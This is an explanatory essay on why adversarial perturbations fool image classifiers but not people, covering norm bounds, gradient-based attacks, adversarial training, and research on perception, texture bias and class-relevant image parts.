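# Why adversarial perturbations fool image classifiers but not people

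## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what is the explanation in dispute?

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture by choosing from a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "ostrich". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers feed the network labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new picture, the network returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class is its answer. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker computes to make a classifier answer wrongly. The changed picture is called an adversarial image or adversarial example. The change typically looks like faint noise, if it is visible at all. For example, a person still sees a dog in the changed picture, but the classifier now returns "cat" with high confidence.

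Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation usually doesn't change the classifier's answer, so a perturbation's direction matters as well as its size. The classes seem well separated, since a good classifier labels nearly every test image correctly, yet each image is very close to one that the classifier puts in a different class. Tanay and Griffin (2016) call this a paradox in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

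### Pixel space and the norm bound

"Direction" and "step" have exact geometric meanings here. A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point in pixel space, which has as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a research collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, are 32×32 pixels and so have 3,072 coordinates. A 224×224 image, a common size for classifiers of ordinary photographs, has 150,528. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1.

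A perturbation, written δ, is then an arrow from one point to another, and the norm bound ε limits its size. An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any single colour value. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Work on CIFAR-10 most often uses an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range.

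That is a small change to one pixel, but an attacker can change every pixel at once. Using the full allowance in all D coordinates produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√D, or about 1.7 for a 32×32 image and 12.2 for a 224×224 image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives D/6 as the expected squared distance between two images of pure random noise. Two such images are therefore roughly 23 apart at the smaller size and 158 apart at the larger. The longest perturbation within the bound is about a thirteenth of that distance at both sizes.

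The bound keeps the perturbation small but does not make it invisible, though people often write as if it did. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted a set of allowed changes that captures what looks similar to people. They took the ℓ∞ bound as a natural choice and left better notions of similarity to later research. Tanay and Griffin point out that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε have the same ℓ∞ size, though nobody would find the two changes equally visible. As *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes, a slight rotation is almost indistinguishable to a person but enormous by any such norm, while some changes with a small norm greatly alter what people see.

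*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested human observers to see whether p-norms, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞, match what people perceive as a small change. None did, and neither did several more elaborate measures. The 3-norm came closest, but attackers mostly use others. Whether people notice a perturbation therefore depends on the people and the particular image, and someone has to check it.

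### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in networks that had performed very well on ordinary test images. They chose a picture and a wrong class, then searched for the change of smallest ℓ2 length that made the network return that class. In their best-known illustration, the network classified several unrelated photographs as "ostrich" after a barely visible change to each. They also found that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, including networks with a different design or different training images. A perturbation is said to transfer when it fools a classifier or a person it was not computed for.

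*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) credits a second group with finding the same fragility independently in the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), approached the problem from computer security, where spammers and malware writers already had good reason to disguise their work. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and of PDF files. In the PDF experiments, they also tested an attacker who could not inspect the target classifier and instead trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. Attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks computed on the target itself.

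### How attackers compute a perturbation, and how defenders respond

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance, as with the ostriches, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

Both use the loss, the number that training tries to make small. It is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the label in question. For an untargeted attack on an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for

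max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

that is, for the allowed perturbation that makes the correct label look worst. For a targeted attack the attacker minimises L(x + δ, t) instead, where t is the chosen wrong class.

The standard way to search is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list with one entry per coordinate, which tells how fast the loss rises as that colour value rises. With an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss (or, with a target, lowers the loss for the target). Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit; this is the projection. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats, often for dozens of steps:

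x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))],

where Π stands for the projection. A single step of full size ε gives a cheaper attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced.

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this, they concluded that other attacks using only gradients will seldom find a perturbation with a much higher loss. The experiment doesn't prove this, since the runs could have missed such a perturbation.

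The usual measure, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the norm bound. Ideally it would count the images for which no successful perturbation exists, but nobody can search every allowed perturbation, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. This difference hardly matters for a standard classifier, one trained on ordinary images without any defence. Salvatore and colleagues tested one with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0%.

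The main defence is adversarial training: training a classifier on perturbed images that keep their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a contest between two optimisations,

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

in which the inner search finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training image and the outer one adjusts the weights θ to keep the loss low even there. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017, and 64% against perturbations that an attacker had computed on some other network. Defenders have raised such figures since. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still judged the best networks nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least not against the perturbations that fool networks.

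### From "pockets" to three claims

Szegedy and colleagues offered little more than a guess about the cause. They suggested that adversarial images might form a set of extremely low probability, so that a test set practically never contains one, and might still be so dense in pixel space that one lies close to virtually every test image. Later authors speak of low-probability "pockets". Szegedy and colleagues compared the set to the rational numbers, and Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a toy classifier. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, yet misclassified rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every number it gets right.

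Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain why training should produce anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues had attributed the vulnerability to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes add up. By 2020 at least half a dozen explanations had been published, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) found none that the field fully accepted.

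The explanation in dispute makes three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true. The first is that the noise affects the class-relevant information in the pixels. The second, which descends from the pockets idea, is that the noise pushes the image off the "learned manifold" to a region where natural images are improbable. The third is that people notice nothing wrong because they rely on other information.

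**Claim A is that the noise overlaps with class-relevant information.** Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, trained a network to split each image into the part a classifier needs to name the class and a remainder. They concluded that perturbations fall mainly in the first part. "Class-relevant" here means relevant to a classifier, not necessarily to people. "Overlap" could mean that the noise spoils evidence for the right class, or that it supplies evidence for a wrong one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the second, bolder view, in which an attack injects features of other classes into the image, and then asks whether these should be called features.

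**Claim B is that the noise moves the image into a low-probability region**, a part of pixel space where natural images are rare. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposed it in this form. Training supplies few or no examples from such a region, so the classifier has little or no chance to learn the right answers there. *PixelDefend* compares this to training on handwritten digits and testing on photographs of house numbers. The claim would also explain transfer, because classifiers trained on the same images lack examples from the same regions.

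Claim B concerns p(x), the probability of the image itself. The classifier's confidence is an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. This estimate need not contain any information about p(x), so a classifier can return "cat" at 99% for an image unlike anything a camera has ever produced.

**Claim C is that people are not fooled because they use different information from classifiers.** *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest statement of this claim. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier comes to depend on any pattern that predicts the class, whether or not a person could make sense of it. Training does not favor features that people recognize, such as a tail or a pair of ears.

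They define this precisely for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive ρ, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above some positive γ even after an adversary has applied to each image the allowed perturbation that lowers y·f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. It predicts the class on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. On this account, adversarial vulnerability is what they call a "human-centric phenomenon", because the errors come from the classifier using patterns that do predict the class but differ from the ones people use.

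But people might be unaffected only because the change is too faint for them to see. In that case, their correct answers are not evidence of which patterns they use. The norm bound does not determine whether people can see the change, so knowing the bound is not enough to rule out this explanation.

### Four things that "the learned manifold" can mean

A manifold is, loosely, a smooth surface inside a larger space, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. The word is common in this literature, but authors who refer to a manifold, or to leaving it, can mean any of four different things.

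In its oldest use, "manifold" means the data manifold, a thin, lower-dimensional surface that researchers suppose natural images lie near. They suppose this because almost every point in pixel space is meaningless static, and natural images differ from one another in far fewer ways than there are coordinates. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses the word in this sense. It distinguishes on-manifold perturbations, which move along the surface and turn one plausible image into another, from off-manifold perturbations, which leave it. The surface is a property of the images, and a classifier may never have learned it.

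Song and colleagues instead use the density of a generative model, a second network trained to assign a probability to any image. Their model computes the probability of each colour value in the image given the values before it, then multiplies these probabilities together. This assigns a number to every point in pixel space but does not define a surface, and a different generative model may give a different number for the same image.

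A third use concerns the classifier's internal features, the lists of numbers that its middle layers compute. Yang and colleagues describe detectors that estimate how densely the features of natural images fill the space of possible features, then flag any input whose features fall in a sparse part of it. Two images with nearly identical pixels can have very different features, so an image with unusual features is not necessarily improbable itself.

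The fourth is the class region, which contains all inputs that a classifier confidently assigns to one class, whether or not they look natural. Salvatore and colleagues call it the network's perceptual manifold and set the threshold at a probability above 0.9. Of the four, the classifier has most clearly learned this one, and here the disputed explanation gets the direction of movement backwards. An attack that makes the classifier label a picture of a dog "cat" with 95% probability has moved the image *into* the learned region for cats.

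### Why claims A and B do not fit together easily

On the stronger reading of claim A, the noise adds real evidence for another class. Evidence that a picture shows a 7 should presumably bring it closer to natural pictures of 7s, but according to claim B, the picture moves to a region with hardly any natural pictures.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed an image of a 3 in steps, each lowering the classifier's score for "3". The classifier soon labelled the image "7", though it looked only slightly like one. They then added a term to the search that rewarded closeness to known 7s. The score fell more slowly, and the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. They argued that the score carries no information about p(x), the probability density of the data, so a search guided only by the score can reach images where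 p(x) is near zero and training has done little to constrain the classifier.

This illustration uses one digit and a very simple classifier, and the changes were easy to see. It also favours one side of the dispute less than it seems to. Tanay and Griffin examined linear classifiers for the same two digits and found that the direction of attack resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, which is class information that people can recognise.

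So both claims can be true at once. The noise may add something typical of 7s while leaving the strokes of the 3 in place, producing a picture that nobody would write as either digit. But the claims give different reasons for the wrong answer. If claim A explains the error, the classifier is responding to evidence that helps it classify ordinary images correctly. Under claim B, it is extrapolating to a kind of image it had no examples of, and the noise need not contain any information about a class.

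## How can a change too small to see alter a classifier's answer?

A classifier combines thousands of colour values into a score for each class, so changes that are tiny in every coordinate can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. If x is the image and w the list of weights, the score is w·x, and a perturbation δ turns it into

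w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

An attacker who can change each colour value by at most ε wants to make w·δ as large as possible. Each product in that sum is largest when the change has the full size ε and the same sign as the weight. The product is then ε times the absolute value of the weight, so the largest possible shift in the score is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

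A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is about 1,505, and with ε = 8/255 the aligned perturbation shifts the score by about 47. If the attacker instead chose the sign of each change by coin toss, most of the products would cancel. The typical shift would then be ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.12, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights (here 3.88). Both perturbations change every colour value by the same amount, so they are equally large under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. But the aligned one shifts the score 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of coordinates.

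This cancellation also makes training with random noise nearly useless as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the images from their one-step attack. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

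Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The success of the one-step attack is some evidence for this. If the loss curved sharply within the bound, the gradient at the original image would be a poor guide to a step of full size. Yet under this attack, the ordinarily trained MNIST network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their best-known example, the photograph classifier GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" after a change to each colour value no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

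### What the linear argument leaves unexplained

A shift of 47 is large only if the score isn't much larger. Tanay and Griffin object that w·x grows with the number of coordinates just as w·δ does, as long as the weights and colour values keep the same distributions. In the worked example, if the signs of the weights have nothing to do with the image, the products in w·x mostly cancel, the score is typically about 2, and a shift of 47 overwhelms it. If every weight is +0.01, the classifier measures brightness, an image of medium brightness scores about 750, and the perturbation moves the score by 6%. The number of coordinates is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why the first classifier is fragile.

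Tanay and Griffin tested the point by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gave each image about 51 times as many pixels. At both sizes, their linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled it on 99% of the test digits looked equally strong. They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to lighten the black half past mid-grey, which would change people's answers too.

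Deep networks also depart from the linear picture. In a linear classifier, noise that adds 47 to the score of one image adds 47 to the score of every other image. Researchers at appliedAI, a German institute, computed perturbations with ε = 0.05 that fooled a network on 99% of their photographs. When they added noise computed for one photograph to another, the network misclassified only 7.2% of the results. The direction that fools the network evidently depends a good deal on the image. Ilyas and colleagues mention two further difficulties with the linear explanation: some adversarial images break the assumption that the classifier is roughly linear nearby, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

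I think the linear argument correctly explains how a small change can have a large effect, but only partly explains why training produces such sensitive classifiers. It also explains little about what the noise looks like. Tanay and Griffin point out that the noise that fools a linear digit classifier is smooth and plainly visible, while the noise that fools GoogLeNet is fine-grained and looks like static.

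### Errors in random noise put the boundary close by

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar picture from ordinary mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), they started from the fact that classifiers sometimes fail on images with random Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Suppose the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the classifier switches from the right class to a wrong one, is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, the distance to the boundary must be

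d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. On a 224×224 image, the noise has a length of about 39, nearly 170 times that distance. So a classifier that correctly names 99 of 100 very noisy copies still gets some image extremely close to the clean one wrong. A perturbation of length 0.23, spread evenly over all the coordinates, changes each colour value by about 0.15 of one step on the 255-step scale.

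Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024. The formula failed for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations better but did not make fewer errors in noise.

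Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that doesn't require a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if any classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies; for the clean original, the only evidence is the measured pattern. But the theorem holds for any fixed way of labelling pictures, including a person's, so people can be better off only by making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues note that networks were well below human level on noisy images.

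Even a network with a very low error rate in noise can have a decision boundary close to an image. With noise of σ = 0.1, a flat boundary at distance 1 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³. Networks in 2019 had far higher error rates. One that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images. The argument makes close adversarial images unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why networks make so many errors in noise that doesn't stop people from recognizing the image.

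Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that an attacker can succeed with a small perturbation even when restricted to a small, random subset of directions. If the decision boundary is nearly flat and the image has D dimensions, a perturbation in a single random direction must be about √D times as long as the shortest one that works. An attacker who can combine m random directions needs a perturbation only about √(D/m) times as long as the shortest. If m is 1% of D, the perturbation must be about 10 times the shortest length, which may still be too small for people to notice in a complex photograph.

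Some changes that nobody designed to fool a classifier can have a similar effect. Ford and colleagues added strong noise to photographs and tested one network on them, and it named 57% correctly. It named only 10% correctly on the published version of the same test, whose makers had saved the noisy photographs as compressed JPEG files, although people find the differences between the two versions hard to spot.

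### What people can detect

People may name a perturbed picture correctly because they cannot see the change, or they may see it and still recognise the object. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to ask people both whether the original and perturbed pictures differ and what each one shows.

Whether people can see a faint pattern depends on its contrast, which is how far its light and dark parts depart from the average brightness. It also depends on spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts peak sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree. Sensitivity falls at lower frequencies because neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit one another, which reduces the effect of gradual changes in lighting. At higher frequencies, the eye's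 optics blur fine light–dark patterns, and the spacing of the colour-sensitive cells limits fine colour patterns.

On a typical modern monitor, about 60 pixels fit into one degree of visual angle, so noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, roughly ten times the frequency people see best. If the viewer halves their distance from the screen, the frequency halves and the noise may become visible, even though its norm is the same.

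The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the image it is added to. A pattern is harder to detect on top of another pattern of similar frequency and orientation, an effect called masking. The higher the contrast of the background pattern, the more contrast the added one needs before people notice it. Noise is therefore much easier to see on a textureless background than on a textured one, as *Learning to Observe* (2019) notes. The same perturbation might be obvious in a clear sky and invisible in grass.

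These limits apply mainly to faint patterns. When patterns are well above the detection threshold, people perceive contrast as nearly the same at all frequencies, which vision scientists call contrast constancy. Poor sensitivity to fine detail can hide a weak perturbation, but it doesn't explain why people still recognise an object under strong, visible noise.

### Equal length, unequal visibility

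Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, measured how much the visibility of a change depends on its direction. They took several models that turn an image x into a list of responses f(x). If A is the matrix of derivatives of f, a small change of length α in direction u changes the responses by about α‖Au‖. Each model therefore predicts that people will notice a change most easily in the direction where ‖Au‖ is largest, and least easily where it is smallest. They computed both directions for six photographs, then showed people each original and a distorted version for one second each, adjusting α until people could pick out the distorted one 75% of the time.

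Measuring a change by its ℓ2 norm assumes that all directions are equally visible, but people's thresholds did not fit that assumption. Simple models of early vision, which adjust their responses to local brightness and contrast, predicted the thresholds best. The early layers of VGG16, an object-recognition network, predicted them better than its later layers did.

A model can also match people on ordinary distortions and fail on these extreme ones. Berardino and colleagues trained several models on human ratings of image quality. A generic network matched the ratings slightly better than the early-vision model did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82, but the early-vision model predicted the detection thresholds much better. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* drew attention to this mismatch in 2024. An attacker searches for extreme directions, where a measure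 that usually agrees with people may be wrong.

The appliedAI researchers found such a failure in LPIPS, a popular measure that compares two images by the responses they produce inside a network. When LPIPS used VGG16, it rated adversarial images as further from the originals than images with noise taken from other photographs, although the two kinds of image looked very similar. The effect nearly vanished for these attacks when LPIPS used a different network. The researchers concluded that it is still necessary to ask people how similar images look.

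### Could the limits of the eye be the whole explanation?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that some famous examples reveal little about how people recognise objects. People see a picture through their eyes, while a classifier usually receives the numbers directly. Limited acuity and contrast sensitivity may filter out noise like that in the panda picture before the brain begins to recognise anything. Often the noise is too small to change any pixel on the monitor, in which case the viewer sees the original picture. In the example from Ford and colleagues, every change in the perturbation of length 0.23 would round to zero if an attacker spread it evenly and then saved the image with 8 bits per colour value.

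This is a good objection to treating the panda as evidence for claim C, that people rely on different information. In such a case, people do use different information, but only in the trivial sense that some of the information never reached them. The objection is much weaker for perturbations at the common bound of 8/255. A monitor can display a change of eight steps, and Cai and colleagues note that even the rounding errors in 8-bit images are often large enough for people to detect. Masking and the noise's high frequency may still hide it in a particular photograph.

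Networks are also not simply better than people at seeing faint detail. Cai and colleagues tested 45 vision models, most of them trained on very large image collections, by comparing each model's internal responses to a plain grey field and to the same field with a faint pattern added. The models tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their sensitivity varied irregularly with the pattern's spatial frequency. They resembled people more closely in masking. The experiment used simple patterns, not photographs, and did not test the models' answers. Still, the result fits the linear argument, in which a classifier reacts strongly to a few faint changes and barely to most, a difference that general acuity would not produce.

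Zhou and Firestone give another reason for caution when the noise is visible, which is that people distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to pick a label from its list and cannot express this distinction. So when a classifier answers "cat" and a person answers "dog", they might still partly agree about what the noise resembles. Behavioural experiments can test this possibility.

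### Shape, texture and frequency

If people and networks rely on different information, the difference should also appear in images without adversarial perturbations. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape almost every time, while convolutional networks, which build their answers from small local filters and were then the standard design, more often chose the texture.

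*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that reading. The supposed textures also contained colours and bits of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage with networks that pool evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. More fundamentally, a forced choice between two conflicting cues shows which one determines the answer, but a network may also depend heavily on the other.

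Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global or local shape, smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original pictures.

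| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The first two networks have the same design, so most of the gap between them presumably comes from training. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP learned from images paired with text. The older style of network depended most on local shape, but it also lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, compared with 2% for people, so the texture hypothesis was partly right about how networks differ from people. Shape and texture also overlap at small scales, and the researchers acknowledge that no filter separates them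 cleanly. In both accounts, older networks rely on local detail more than people do.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. In the same study, networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. One would expect this if training rewards whatever predicts the class. But Burgert and colleagues did not test any of these networks with adversarial perturbations, and CLIP's close match to people in the table is not evidence that it resists them.

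Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, connected visual preferences to attacks. They added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs in one band of spatial frequencies at a time and recorded how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the viewer relies on that band. The 14 people relied on a band one octave wide, meaning that its upper limit was twice its lower limit. The 76 networks relied on bands two to four times as wide in octaves, extending to both coarser and finer detail. Noise outside the human band can therefore reduce a network's accuracy without affecting people's, even when people can see the noise clearly.

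Results from adversarially trained networks suggest that a wide band is not the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, even though earlier research had found these perturbations to be concentrated at high frequencies. Among these networks, the width, centre and sensitivity of the band together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. But adversarial training, which reduces the vulnerability, had made the band wider and so less like the human one. If a wide band were the main cause, the training should have narrowed it. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but in their own correlations, wider bands went with greater robustness.

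## Do perturbations fall on the class-relevant part of an image?

A perturbation that changes a classifier's answer must change something the classifier responds to, so in this sense it must fall on the class-relevant part of the image. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) makes this exact for a linear layer, a step in which a network multiplies its input by a matrix. Changes to the input in some directions don't affect the layer's output, and any perturbation splits in exactly one way into a harmless part along those directions and a harmful part at right angles to them. But random noise splits the same way, and it rarely changes the answer. Claim A is interesting only if it means something stronger, that the perturbation falls on information that helps the classifier name ordinary images.

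### Splitting an image in two

Yang and colleagues tested this by training two networks together. One is a variational autoencoder, which reduces an image x to a short code z and rebuilds an approximation G(x) from the code. The other is a classifier D, which receives only the remainder, R(x) = x − G(x). Adding G(x) and R(x) gives back the original image exactly. Training minimises the average of L_G + γL_D, where

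L_G = −E[log p(x|z)] + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

L_D = −log D(x − G(x))[y].

The first term of L_G is small when the rebuilt image resembles the original. The second, with weight β, penalises codes whose distribution q(z|x) departs from a standard Gaussian p(z), which limits how much information about the image the code can hold. L_D is small when D gives the correct label y a high probability. Rebuilding the image conflicts with classifying the remainder, since a perfect copy would leave D a blank remainder, and D would receive the whole image only if G(x) were blank. The number γ sets the balance between these two goals.

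Yang and colleagues expected the code to record what matters most for rebuilding the picture, such as lighting and background colours, and the remainder, R(x), to contain the features that identify the class. In their examples, R(x) did show mainly the ears and noses of dogs and the eyes of parrots. They call R(x) "class-essential" and G(x) "class-redundant".

Yang and colleagues trained the pair on unaltered images only. They then attacked a separate, standard classifier with projected gradient descent at 8/255 and ran the clean and attacked images through the same autoencoder. On Restricted ImageNet, a 203-class subset of ImageNet, the perturbation had an average ℓ2 length of 39.1. It changed R by 41.0 and G by 16.6. These lengths were measured on standardised colour values, where 8/255 becomes about 0.14, so they can't be compared with lengths on the 0-to-1 scale. The team also computed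 the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features inside a particular network. The FID was 22.3 between the clean and attacked versions of R and only 0.9 between those of G. They concluded that attacks mainly change the class-essential part, R.

The changes in R and G add up to the perturbation as vectors, so the lengths of 41.0 and 16.6 are not shares of it. The change in R is longer than the whole perturbation, which means the two changes must partly cancel. Some of the change in R therefore comes from the autoencoder, which rebuilt the attacked image differently. In G, the largest change to any single colour value averaged 0.39, although the attacker had changed no value by more than 0.14.

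R(x) also has a much smaller average length than G(x), 128 against 398, so a change of a given length alters it proportionally more. This explains most of the gap in another result, where the cosine similarity between clean and attacked versions was 0.946 for R and 0.9997 for G. If a change of length 41 had been made to G(x) instead, at right angles to it, the similarity would still have been 0.995. The FID depends on a network's features, so it may exaggerate the visible effect of adversarial noise, as LPIPS can.

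### Would random noise end up in the same place?

An autoencoder with a short code cannot record thousands of independent random numbers, so nearly all the random noise added to a photograph would presumably end up in R too. If this mostly harmless noise lands in R just as adversarial noise does, then landing in R isn't evidence of an attack on class information. Yang and colleagues don't report a test with random noise in the main paper or its supplement. They did repeat the measurement with larger perturbations, up to the full range of colour values, but all of these were adversarial.

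Another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, comes closer. It compared perturbations computed against a standard classifier with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained one, using the same autoencoder and norm bound. Those computed against the standard classifier had an average length of 5.6 and changed G by only 1.1. Those computed against the adversarially trained classifier had an average length of 6.6 and changed G by 4.1, almost as much as they changed R (4.7). So the autoencoder doesn't discard every small change. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the adversarially trained classifier relies on both parts of the image.

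A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of perturbation differ in coarseness, and that a short code can record coarse patterns more easily than fine ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that, on CIFAR-10, attacks on standard classifiers used mostly high spatial frequencies, and that adversarial training shifted them towards lower ones. We would expect this pattern if the autoencoder simply kept coarse changes and dropped fine ones.

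But on ImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found that attacks on standard classifiers already used low to middle frequencies, so the loss of fine detail explains less there. When they restricted attacks to one frequency at a time, high-frequency attacks succeeded most often against standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, and low-frequency attacks did best on the ImageNet data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found a similar difference by filtering finished perturbations. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part did more on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) divided images into frequency bands differently and found perturbations mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency range on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of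 its filters cleanly separated the perturbation from the image.

In Yang and colleagues' data, G changed by 42% of the perturbation's length on Restricted ImageNet and by 20% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding that ImageNet perturbations are coarser, but the comparison is rough because the two autoencoders had different designs.

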